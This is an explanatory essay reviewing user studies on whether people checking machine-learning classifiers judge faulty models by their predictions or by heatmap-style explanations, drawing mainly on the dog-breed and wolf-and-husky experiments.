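# Why people checking a machine-learning model look at its predictions and not at its explanations

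## What a person has to go on when checking a model

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Programmers collect examples whose classes they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until most of its answers on those examples are right. Modern image classifiers have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them how the program sorts its inputs. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that produce an explanation alongside each answer, hoping that a person checking the model will see why it gave that answer and catch models that nobody should use. User studies have so far found mixed evidence that these explanations help. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that the 54 people in their study judged dog-breed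 classifiers primarily by the predictions, even with explanations on the screen.

Suppose a classifier that chooses among ten breeds of dog is given a photograph of a beagle standing in a canyon. The class it assigns, here "beagle", is the predicted label. The classifier's accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly, and developers normally measure this on images they kept out of training. Adebayo and colleagues had 400 photographs of each breed and set aside 25 per breed for the final test. A person checking the model may never see its test accuracy, and may have only an apparent accuracy, the share of correct labels among the handful of photographs in front of them.

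The explanation beside the label is often a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists feature attributions among the most common types of explanation. For a photograph of *d* numbers, the method takes the photograph, the model and the model's output for one class, and returns *d* scores. The simplest version, the gradient, measures how much the output for "beagle" would change if one pixel changed very slightly. A variant called SmoothGrad repeats that calculation on noisy copies of the photograph and averages the results. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Software then displays the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

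A heatmap shows where in an image the model found something, but not how the model used it, as Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies. Heat on a beagle's ear could mean that the model responded to the ear's length, colour or outline.

### Right labels, wrong reasons

Adebayo and colleagues define a bug as contamination, in training or in use, that causes a model to make incorrect predictions or to learn associations that will cause errors. No classifier is right every time, so a faulty model is one that predicts wrongly more often than the job allows, or predicts correctly for reasons that will fail on other data. The contamination can be in the training data, for instance when some of the labels are wrong; in the parameters, when an error in the code resets part of a trained network; or in the inputs, when someone gives a breed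 classifier a breed that was not among its training classes.

For anyone reading heatmaps, the most important kind of contaminated training data is data with a spurious signal, an input feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues created one by giving each dog breed its own background. Every beagle in the training set stood in front of a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in front of snow. A model can do well on such data by learning the backgrounds.

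A model's label and its reason for that label can each be right or wrong independently, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Right reason: the model uses the dog | Wrong reason: the model uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | The beagle in the canyon gets "beagle", with the heat on its ears and muzzle | The beagle in the canyon gets "beagle", with the heat on the canyon wall |
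| **Wrong label** | The beagle gets "Saint Bernard", with the heat on its brown and white coat | The same beagle, moved onto snow, gets "Great Pyrenees", with the heat on the snow |

Each cell describes a type of prediction, and one model can make several types. The same classifier, trained on the scenery above, could produce both entries in the right-hand column. "Right reason" applies only loosely in the bottom row, where the model used the correct part of the picture but still got the breed wrong.

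Anyone who knows dogs can see without a heatmap that something is wrong in the bottom row. In the top row, the photograph and label are the same and only the heatmap differs, so a person cannot detect the problem from the label, even with better knowledge of dogs.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which all the birds had sky behind them and all the dogs had a bamboo forest. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy both on test pictures with the same arrangement and on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, which confirms that it had learned the backgrounds. The same network trained on ordinary pictures reached 94 per cent on its own test. These figures give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the model is faulty than if it is sound. For a right label, the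 ratio is 0.97 divided by 0.94, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence either way. For a wrong label, it is 0.03 divided by 0.06, or 0.5, so a mistake would, if anything, be slight evidence that the model is sound.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same practical distinction between two kinds of bug. When a bug has scrambled a model's parameters, its predictions go wrong, and developers who monitor the standard performance figures will notice. Bugs that leave a model right for the wrong reasons are hard to find from predictions and raw data, and the standard figures miss them as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a classifier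 that used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

For the beagle with the heat on the canyon wall, the explanation is the only evidence of the fault on the screen, and for this type of fault it is mostly good evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps from their sky-and-bamboo network with the maps that the background alone would produce, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The 15 attribution methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 against a stricter standard, an ideal map with all of the heat on the background, so some methods showed the fault much more clearly than others.

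The person also has to see an input that contains the signal. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest scored 47.5 per cent, no better than chance, on test reviews containing that word. Such reviews made up less than 3.3 per cent of the data, so someone who checked a few reviews at random would probably never come across the bug, however carefully they read the explanations.

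### Is it correct, is it fit for use, what will it do next

Participants answer different questions in different user studies, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

In many studies, participants judge whether a particular prediction is correct. Usually they have to make a decision, and the model suggests an answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had people judge from a table of grades and background data whether a university student would graduate or drop out, then showed them a model's suggestion and let them revise their answer. For the photograph, the equivalent question is "is this dog a beagle?", which a person can answer without any view about the model.

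A second question is whether the model is fit for use. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants playing quality testers at a company whether the model was "ready to be sold to customers". Idahl and colleagues describe experiments in which other researchers showed people two models with similar measured performance, only one of which had a bug, and asked which they preferred.

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output for a new input. For example, they might predict what label this classifier will give the beagle if someone moves it onto snow.

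A correct prediction, or even a short run of them, does not make a model fit for use, as the canyon example shows for a single prediction. A model that mislabels one photograph in five will still get four in a row right about 41 per cent of the time. A model that is fit for use can also be wrong about the dog in the photograph being checked.

Forward simulation looks like the strictest of the three, but a person can often forecast an accurate model without knowing its rule. If the classifier is right 97 per cent of the time, a person who knows dog breeds can forecast its output 97 per cent of the time by naming the breed, without learning anything about canyons. The test measures knowledge of the model's rule only on inputs the model gets wrong. Forecasting a model's output is also different from judging the model, since somebody may know exactly what a model will do and have no opinion on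 whether to sell it. A person may also be sure that a model is broken without being able to forecast its output, as when an error has reset the last layer of the network and the labels look arbitrary.

The experimental results also differ. Adebayo and colleagues report that Alqaraawi and colleagues found heatmaps improved people's understanding of a model's behaviour but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Müller found that, across the literature, heatmaps tended to help in tasks about the model when the model's prediction was wrong, but helped in tasks about the image only when the prediction was right. She also describes three experiments in which one research group gave participants the same task of predicting the model's output. Heatmaps helped when participants had to detect a bias or understand how the model distinguished similar leaves, but not when they had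 to understand why it confused two species of fox.

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 28 asked people to classify images with a model's help. Only two asked people whether they would recommend the model, and both are by Adebayo and colleagues. The 28 classification studies are evidence about how people treat explanations in general, but they do not directly show how people would judge whether a model is faulty.

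### Three ways of not using an explanation

Suppose a tester is shown the beagle in the canyon, with the heatmap highlighting the rock, and approves the model. The tester may never have looked at the heatmap. They may have looked but misunderstood it, perhaps taking the red patch for the part of the picture the model had ruled out. Or they may have understood that the model had used the rock, given that little weight, and gone by the label. The verdict is the same in all three cases, but a clearer heatmap could help only in the second.

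There is some evidence that people do not look closely at explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of their explanations, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent under five seconds on the explanation. The researchers came to think that they had hidden the instruction too well. It was also in the easiest task, where the model's suggestion matched every participant's own first answer, and across the study people spent only about half as long on matching suggestions. The result supports the narrower claim that people skim explanations they have no reason to consult.

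*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) describes a case in which a user could look at an explanation without understanding it. The attribution method SHAP can present its scores as bars, one for each feature, and the scale of the plots varied. The bars were long even when every feature had only a small influence, so a user who did not check the scale could mistake them all for large contributions.

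Researchers can use eye tracking to find out where people look when they check a model. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 clinically trained people look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. When the AI recommendation was wrong, people who could open a card naming the region and the signs to check looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often, and spent longer looking at the X-ray. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result from 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians fixated on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe (962 times against 704 on average), but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.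 The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The physicians' ratings of how useful they found each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, so such ratings are a poor substitute for eye tracking.

Gaze data also need careful reading. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding an explanation raised the median share of viewing time on the advice area from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while participants looked less intensely at the shift plan they were meant to check. The advice and the explanation shared one area of the screen, so the increase could have come from reading the explanation or rereading the advice. Time on the page is easier to collect but less precise. The timer in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*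 (2026) kept running while participants entered their ratings, and the researchers had decided in advance not to use the times as a measure of mental load.

Where people look and how long they spend don't show whether they understood what they saw. Testing that requires questions with right and wrong answers, because people often feel that they understand more than they can demonstrate, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three classifiers, using images that the researchers had selected so that only a person who grasped the explanations could choose correctly. It also helps to ask about what an explanation doesn't state. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people best understood the stated content of the explanations they found easy, but those explanations also misled them most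 about what was not stated. A tester might read the canyon heatmap correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model ignores the dog in every other photograph.

We can measure how much weight people give an explanation only by comparing their verdicts with those of a control group that sees the same photographs and labels without the explanation. Spillner and colleagues included such a group. When the model disagreed with a participant's first answer, a written explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the model's answer by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting the same information in the data table had no detectable effect on switching, even though people spent 1.9 times as long on the suggestion as they did with no explanation. The study had no comprehension questions, so we can't tell whether people misread the highlights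 or understood them and set them aside.

People can also change their verdict for the worse after reading an explanation. Participants with no experience of AI who read the written explanations gave up a correct first answer for the model's wrong one 73.3 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they gave up a wrong answer for the model's right one (76.7 per cent). A better test for the beagle would keep the photograph and the label fixed, but show some testers a heat map highlighting the dog and others one highlighting the canyon wall. An eye tracker would record who looked at the map. Researchers would ask what the map showed only after the verdict, since the questions might make people study it more closely. If the testers who had looked at the map and could say what it showed approved both models equally often, that would be good evidence that they understood the explanation and gave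 it little weight.

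## The dog-breed study: what participants used to reject faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through the mailing list of a medium-sized North American university. Over 80 per cent reported past experience with machine learning, which the researchers checked with short questions, including one about regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from fitting noise in its training data. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo's doctoral thesis (2022), describes the same experiment in more detail. Most participants were students or university staff, and the most common age was 24.

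The researchers gave the quality testers a short guide to the ten breeds the models could name. They had picked these breeds because they knew them. The testers then judged one model at a time from photographs of four breeds, each shown with the model's label and a heatmap. A note on the training screen explained that the heatmap showed the parts of the image the model had relied on. The researchers told the testers to use both the label and the heatmap when rating whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely").

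After each rating, participants gave a reason. The options were that the breed was wrong on some or all of the images, that the breeds were correct, that the explanation highlighted the part of the image they expected, or that it did not. Participants could also write their own reason.

The heatmaps came from Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The researchers chose Gradient because many other methods build on it, SmoothGrad because it resists manipulation, and Integrated Gradients because other teams had already used it for debugging. They divided the participants into three groups and rotated the methods, so that each group saw the same set of photographs with a different method's heatmaps. For any one model, the photographs and labels were therefore the same across methods, and only the heatmaps differed.

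Each participant answered 21 questions, three for each of seven models, plus a repeated question to check their attention. The published paper covers five of the seven models. One of the omitted models had the top half of its layers reset. The other was trained on data in which 75 per cent of the photographs had a background tied to the breed, and it was 89.0 per cent accurate on similar pictures. Its omission is unfortunate because developers are more likely to encounter partly contaminated data than data in which every photograph has a background tied to the breed.

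### One sound model and four faulty conditions

All the models were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained to name the ten breeds. The sound model learned from ordinary photographs and labelled 91.0 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

The researchers damaged another copy by resetting its last layer to random values. Its accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten breeds. They trained a third on photographs with randomly assigned breed labels, and it reached 11.8 per cent. Either model would usually get at most one of the four photographs on the screen right.

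Adebayo and colleagues use the heading of mislabelled training examples for both the random-label condition and a computational test of a much milder fault. In that test they flipped 10 per cent of the labels in their bird-and-dog data, and the resulting model still labelled 88 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For individual training pictures, they then compared heatmaps from a model that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong label. The two heatmaps looked alike, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on the similarity index. The computational test was about finding single mislabelled pictures in a model that mostly works, while the testers were judging a model trained entirely on random labels.

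Real data sets can have well over 10 per cent of their labels wrong without the labels being random. Adebayo cites an inspection of a thousand examples from the Google Emotions data set that found errors in about 30 per cent of the labels. The user study does not show whether people would notice a fault of that size.

In the out-of-distribution condition, the researchers gave the sound model photographs of breeds it had not seen in training. It could only answer with one of the ten breeds it knew, so every label was wrong. It is debatable whether a tester should reject this model, since participants were supposed to approve the same model in the normal condition. Someone who had read the guide might reasonably have thought it fit for sale to customers whose dogs belonged to those ten breeds.

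Testers judged the spurious model on photographs with the same breed-specific backgrounds as its training data. It was 99.1 per cent accurate on such photographs. Its labels therefore looked better than the sound model's, and a tester who relied on labels alone should have preferred it.

### How participants rated them

The ratings below come from the paper and its appendix, and the accuracy figures come from the thesis. The researchers show the ratings for the last two conditions only in a chart.

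| Condition | Correct labels on test images | Median rating (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients) | Mean rating (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.0% | 4, 4, 3 | 3.88, 3.77, 2.805 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 99.1% | 2, 2, 3 | 2.35, 1.98, 3.05 |
| Random training labels | 11.8% | 1, 2, 1 (as printed) | not given, 1.31, 1.94 |
| Reset last layer | 9.8% | chart only | not given |
| Out-of-distribution breeds | none | chart only | not given |

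The printed median of 2 for SmoothGrad in the random-label condition must be wrong. On a scale that starts at 1, a median of 2 means that at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean would have to be at least 1.5, but the appendix gives a mean of 1.31. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were probably swapped, which would fit the higher mean for Integrated Gradients.

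Participants were fairly willing to sell the normal model when they saw Gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps. Their reasons included the heatmaps as well as the labels. With Gradient, 30 per cent said the heatmap had highlighted the part of the image they expected, as did 40 per cent with SmoothGrad.

Participants firmly rejected the random-label model, and Adebayo and colleagues report that participants "overwhelmingly" gave wrong labels as the reason. They also rejected the model with the reset last layer because of its labels, and seldom mentioned the heatmaps.

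The paper and Adebayo's thesis differ somewhat on the out-of-distribution condition. According to the paper, participants declined to recommend the model because its labels were wrong, and this was one of the conditions in which they rejected the model convincingly. In the thesis, Adebayo groups it with the spurious condition, where recommendations varied widely and he sees no definite conclusion. Some of that variation may come from participants who disagreed about whether to blame the model for errors on unfamiliar breeds.

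The reasons changed with the spurious model. The researchers write that, for all three methods, a majority said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. ("Majority" may mean only the largest share, since the scale on their chart of reasons is marked no higher than 40 per cent.) Ratings were low with Gradient and SmoothGrad but more spread out than for the other faulty models, and some participants still recommended the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were unsure about this model and did not reject it outright.

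### Did the heatmaps change anyone's verdict?

The paper's main claim, that participants relied primarily on the predictions, fairly summarizes the reasons they gave when the labels were visibly wrong, but it fits the spurious model less well. That model's labels didn't look wrong, yet with both Gradient and SmoothGrad, at least half of the participants rated it 1 or 2, and they most often chose the heatmap as their reason.

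Odd-looking photographs can't account for the low ratings, which appeared with only two of the three methods. The researchers made the photographs by cropping dogs or by cutting them out of their original pictures and putting them on new backgrounds. Participants who saw these same photographs with Integrated Gradients heatmaps still gave the model a mean rating of 3.05, slightly higher than they gave the normal model.

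The appendix includes a direct test of whether the heatmaps mattered. For each condition, the researchers ran an analysis of variance, which checks whether the average ratings for the three methods differ by more than chance would explain, given the scatter in the ratings. The differences were significant in three of the five conditions: normal (p < 0.0001), spurious (p < 0.0001) and random labels (p < 0.0007). They were not significant for the reset last layer (p = 0.085) or the out-of-distribution breeds (p = 0.109). Adebayo describes a standard one-way analysis, which assumes that different people rated each method, although every participant rated all three. Ignoring that link usually makes a test less sensitive, so it is unlikely to explain the significant results. Those results would also remain significant after a correction for running seven such tests.

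Since the photographs and labels were the same for each method, the heatmaps must have changed people's verdicts in those three conditions. Whether they helped depended on the method. The normal model's mean was higher than the spurious model's by 1.53 points with Gradient and 1.79 points with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients, the spurious model's mean was 0.245 points higher. The researchers did not test that last difference, and it may be due to chance. The more cautious reading is that people who saw Integrated Gradients could not tell the normal model from the spurious one, which had learned the scenery.

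No one would have expected this from the computational results. In the sky-and-bamboo experiment, Integrated Gradients came closest of all 15 methods to the ideal background map, scoring 0.70 against 0.62 for Gradient and 0.63 for SmoothGrad. That experiment used a smaller network and different pictures, so the scores might not carry over to the dog breeds. Even so, a method can score well on a similarity index while people using it still can't see the fault.

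One possible reason is the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's summed gradients by the difference between that pixel and a blank starting image. The researchers set that image to the lowest possible pixel values, usually solid black, so a black pixel scores zero regardless of how the model uses it. On a photograph of a Newfoundland, a breed that is often black, the heatmap could leave out most of the dog even if the model had relied on it. Participants might then have distrusted a sound model. If they couldn't make much sense of the heatmaps and relied on the labels instead, they would also have rated the spurious model slightly higher, because its labels were better. The study did not test this explanation, and participants' stated reasons don't show whether it is right, since they complained about the spurious model's heatmaps with all three methods.

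The random-label condition fits less well with the claim that people judged models by their labels. The great majority of participants said they rejected this model because its labels were wrong. But its mean rating was 1.94 with Integrated Gradients heatmaps and 1.31 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, even though the labels were identical. The heatmaps must have influenced the ratings too, although the reasons participants chose did not show this.

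### Weaknesses in the design

The study had no group that saw only photographs and labels. If such a group had given the normal model an average of 3.8, Gradient heatmaps would have added nothing to people's judgement, and Integrated Gradients would have made it worse by about a point. If the group had given it 2.8, Gradient would have helped and Integrated Gradients would have made no difference. The study's figures fit both possibilities equally well.

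No participant saw heatmaps without labels, so we don't know whether people could have caught the broken models from the heatmaps alone. The labels had already pushed most ratings of those models close to the bottom of the scale. Participants may have ignored the heatmaps, or they may have found them just as damning but had little room to rate the models lower.

It is also unclear how much the heatmaps could have helped. When Adebayo and colleagues reset the layers of a large network one after another, they compared each new heatmap with the one from the intact network. A tester sees only the heatmap of the model on the screen, so they cannot make that comparison. In a computational test of unfamiliar inputs, the researchers used pictures of clothing to compare heatmaps from a network trained on clothing with heatmaps from networks trained on other things. The three methods in the user study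 scored between 0.46 and 0.70 for visual similarity, even though the pixel rankings were almost unrelated. A person sees the overall pattern and cannot read off the ranks. Some participants may have looked at the heatmaps, found nothing wrong, and then turned to the labels.

The subject was also familiar, since most people can recognise a pug and the guide had just shown participants all ten breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the reliance on labels might be a consequence of the dog-breed task, and that it is unclear whether it would persist where people have no expertise or prior knowledge. Adebayo suggests that when people know the subject, the label can tell them enough that they don't need to inspect the heatmap. Someone with no medical training checking a classifier of chest X-rays would not know which labels were wrong. They might pay more attention to the explanations,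 or they might trust the labels, and we can't tell which from the dog-breed study.

### What the reviewers said

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The first reviewer pointed out that participants could apparently select only one reason for each recommendation. Some may have used both the labels and the heatmaps, and the reviewer thought they would naturally pick the labels, which are "more obvious and objective than explanations".

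The evidence from stated reasons is open to a serious objection, because the reasons people choose show only what they found most important or easiest to defend. A tester whose doubt about a model came 70% from its wrong labels and 30% from its heatmaps would choose the labels on every question about that model. If all 54 participants were like this, the chart would show complete reliance on labels, even though 30% of the doubt came from the heatmaps. The difference in ratings for the random-label model suggests that something like this did happen. Labels may still have counted for more, and rightly so if a wrong label is better evidence of a fault than a strange heatmap.

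A second reviewer considered the finding unoriginal because Lai and Tan had described the same reliance on predictions in a 2019 study of deception detection. This reviewer also wanted to know more about the participants' prior knowledge, since people who understand machine learning would watch for spurious signals, and it matters whether testers know what the training data looked like. Over 80 per cent of the participants reported experience with machine learning, so many probably knew that classifiers can learn to rely on backgrounds. Less experienced people shown the same heatmaps might therefore rate the spurious model higher.

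The third reviewer objected that the paper makes claims about explanation methods in general but tested only image classifiers. The reviewer also argued that someone who wants to know why a model misclassified an image should explain the model's loss, which measures how far its answer is from the correct one, rather than its output. Participants saw heatmaps that explained the output. For a beagle labelled "Saint Bernard", such a heatmap shows what led to that label, while a heatmap of the loss would show what led to the error. People might have found heatmaps of the loss more useful for rejecting faulty models, though nobody has shown this for the dog breeds.

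Because participants could select only one reason, the first reviewer suggested letting them select several, or asking only about images that the model had labelled correctly. Allowing several reasons would have shown how often people used the heatmaps alongside the labels, though it would still have relied on self-report. Using only correctly labelled images would have ruled out wrong labels as a reason, so any remaining difference between ratings for sound and faulty models would have had to come from the heatmaps or the pictures.

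The spurious condition comes close to this second design. Its model was 99.1 per cent accurate, so participants would rarely have seen a wrong label, and they mostly explained their ratings by the heatmaps. But the fault in those heatmaps was easy to describe, because they highlighted background, such as a canyon, that was clearly not part of the dog. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) went on to examine the harder case, in which the user does not know what the spurious signal is.

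## Faulty models whose predictions look right

For their second study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, including 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. They again asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They added a control condition in which people saw only the model's predictions. They also split the participants at random into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals.

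Only one class in this paper came with a signal, whereas every breed in the 2020 study had its own background. The signal was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a signal, the researchers added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model's answer switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if its answer switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

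They tested three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap, as before. TCAV measures how strongly the model's output for a class responds to a concept, such as floppy ears. The user chooses the concept and supplies example pictures of it. Training-point ranking orders the training pictures by their estimated influence on the model's error for the picture being checked.

| Median rating (1 to 5) | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
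|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results, apparently meaning that the mean rating differed from the mean with predictions only.

### A lower rating is not a detection

People who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 whether or not they had been warned. The warning raised a concern they had no way to check, and the warned group rated the normal model lower than the spurious one.

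People who weren't warned gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each of the three explanations, and all three sets of ratings differed significantly from those of the control group, which saw only predictions. If people had ignored the explanations, their ratings should have matched the control group's. The 2020 study had no such comparison, so this is better evidence that people give explanations some weight when the labels look right. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the normal model stayed at 4, which suggests that people weren't becoming more doubtful about every model. This evidence is shaky, though, because the average ratings in those two cases also differed from the control group's, and the medians don't show in which direction.

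A tester who gives a model a 3, the middle of the scale, has not rejected it. A faulty model's rating also has to be lower than a sound model's. Training-point ranking fails this test completely, since people who used it gave both models a 3, with or without a warning. They became less willing to recommend any model, which would not help a company decide which one to sell.

Only warned TCAV users gave the spurious model a median rating as low as 2, and Adebayo and colleagues count this as the one case in which participants rejected it. But warned TCAV users also gave the normal model a 3. The gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have made people harsher on both models without making them any better at telling them apart. On the other hand, warned people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model a point above the normal one, and the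 TCAV users did much better than that. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show which reading is right.

TCAV may do best because its scores are named, so someone who has heard that the model might rely on a tag can look for a score for tags, if somebody included one. With a training-point ranking, the user has to notice that the top-ranked pictures all contain the same tag. The researchers also found that when a model relied on a spurious signal, more of its top-ranked training pictures belonged to the correct class, which would make the faulty model look better to someone who hadn't noticed the tag.

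The computational half of the paper shows a different problem with the heatmaps. On dog photographs with a tag added, SmoothGrad heatmaps from the spurious model scored 0.76 for similarity to an ideal map with all the heat on the tag. Those from the normal model, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.73. With the plain gradient, the normal model scored higher than the spurious one (0.76 against 0.71). These scores are not probabilities, but they suggest that heat on a tag has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a tester would be right to give it little weight. For the blurred background, the spurious model's SmoothGrad heatmaps scored only 0.30, so a tester had little to see. The heatmaps, more than the people reading them, may therefore explain why warned SmoothGrad users stayed at 3.

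Some participants may also have found the signal and recommended the model anyway, since a deployment rating depends on both what people notice and how much they mind it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore dropped the deployment question and asked people which features the model used.

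### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations expose this kind of fault is the wolf-and-husky experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

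The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and marks the parts of the picture that most influenced its label. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

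The second pair of numbers is more impressive, because general unease could lead someone to lower a rating but not to name "snow". Nearly everyone in this experiment identified the actual fault. The ratings in the 2022 study could not have shown this, even if people there had identified the fault too.

However, a careful student in this experiment could detect the fault from the labels alone. Two of the ten were wrong, and the researchers had chosen them to be revealing: a wolf without snow that the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow that it called a wolf. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students had worked out, or at least guessed, that the classifier was relying on snow. Two mistakes in ten is also poor for a choice between two animals, which may be why 17 of the students already distrusted the classifier. Students could then use the explanations to confirm a suspicion that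 the labels had raised, while the 2022 participants who had no warning had to form the suspicion themselves.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked directly how the algorithm told the animals apart, which invites people to look for a rule before seeing the explanations. The signal was a large patch of snow that anyone could recognise. The students had learned about spurious correlations in their courses, whereas about half of the 2022 participants had never trained a model. Nobody in the experiment judged a sound classifier. If LIME had highlighted some of the background for a sound classifier too, the students might have distrusted that one as well. The high scores for the normal model's heatmaps in the later study suggest this could happen.

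Another difference is that the same people answered twice, always without explanations first. By the second round they had had longer to think about the pictures, and being asked the same questions again may have made them think they should change their answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise another study for this fixed order, because what people learn in the first round carries over to the second. They ran their own version of the wolf-and-husky task with separate groups of about 30 people, as part of the three experiments Müller describes. Participants studied images with the classifier's labels, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its labels for new images without heatmaps.

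By the last of three sessions, people who had trained without explanations predicted 62.9 per cent of the classifier's labels correctly, where guessing between two answers would give about 50. The figure was 78.0 per cent with SmoothGrad and 84.1 per cent with Grad-CAM, which produces coarser heatmaps from a network's internal layers. It was only 61.4 per cent for a group whose heatmaps marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier. So the order of the rounds can't be the whole reason for the 2016 result. People do learn about a background signal from informative heatmaps, at least when their task is to predict what the classifier will do. Colin and colleagues did not ask whether participants trusted the classifier.

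People without machine-learning training can sometimes use explanations to spot a faulty model too. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One had been trained on the original messages, which contained author names and header details that gave the answer away, and it was 94.0 per cent accurate on test messages from the same source. The other had been trained on a version with many of those clues removed, and it was 88.6 per cent accurate. But on web pages from elsewhere, the first was 57.3 per cent accurate and the second 69.0 per cent. Workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly with every method of producing the explanations, whereas anyone going by test accuracy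 would have picked the worse classifier.

This study had no group without explanations, so we don't know how many workers would have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone. The side-by-side layout probably helped a lot. An author's name among one classifier's important words looks much more suspicious when the other classifier relies on words about religion. Testers in both dog-breed studies rated models without a side-by-side comparison.

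### What people find without an explanation

Like the 12 students who named the snow early, some people in another study worked out what a model was using from its predictions. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people looked at pictures of two kinds of invented animal, sorted by the model's prediction. Shown only these pictures, 43 per cent found that the model was using the animals' colour and 47 per cent their rotation. The researchers had designed these signals to be hard to spot, so the percentages don't carry over to other tasks.

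Sixt and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with a baseline in a study of 240 people. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures, ordered from those the model classified most confidently as one animal to those it classified most confidently as the other. The model was 96.7 per cent accurate, so individual labels revealed little about which features it used. People using the grid identified the relevant features better than people who saw explanations based on automatically discovered concepts. They did about as well as people who saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the model's prediction, although the counterfactuals helped with some features.

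People can spot a pattern in fifty predictions sorted by the model's confidence. The 2020 study showed them four photographs of dogs, which is too few for that. Studies of hidden signals may overstate how much explanations help because they give people so few predictions to compare.

### An accurate model that used only race and gender

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a faulty model. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because almost everyone in the data had passed, the model was 93.7 per cent accurate. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 per cent accurate.

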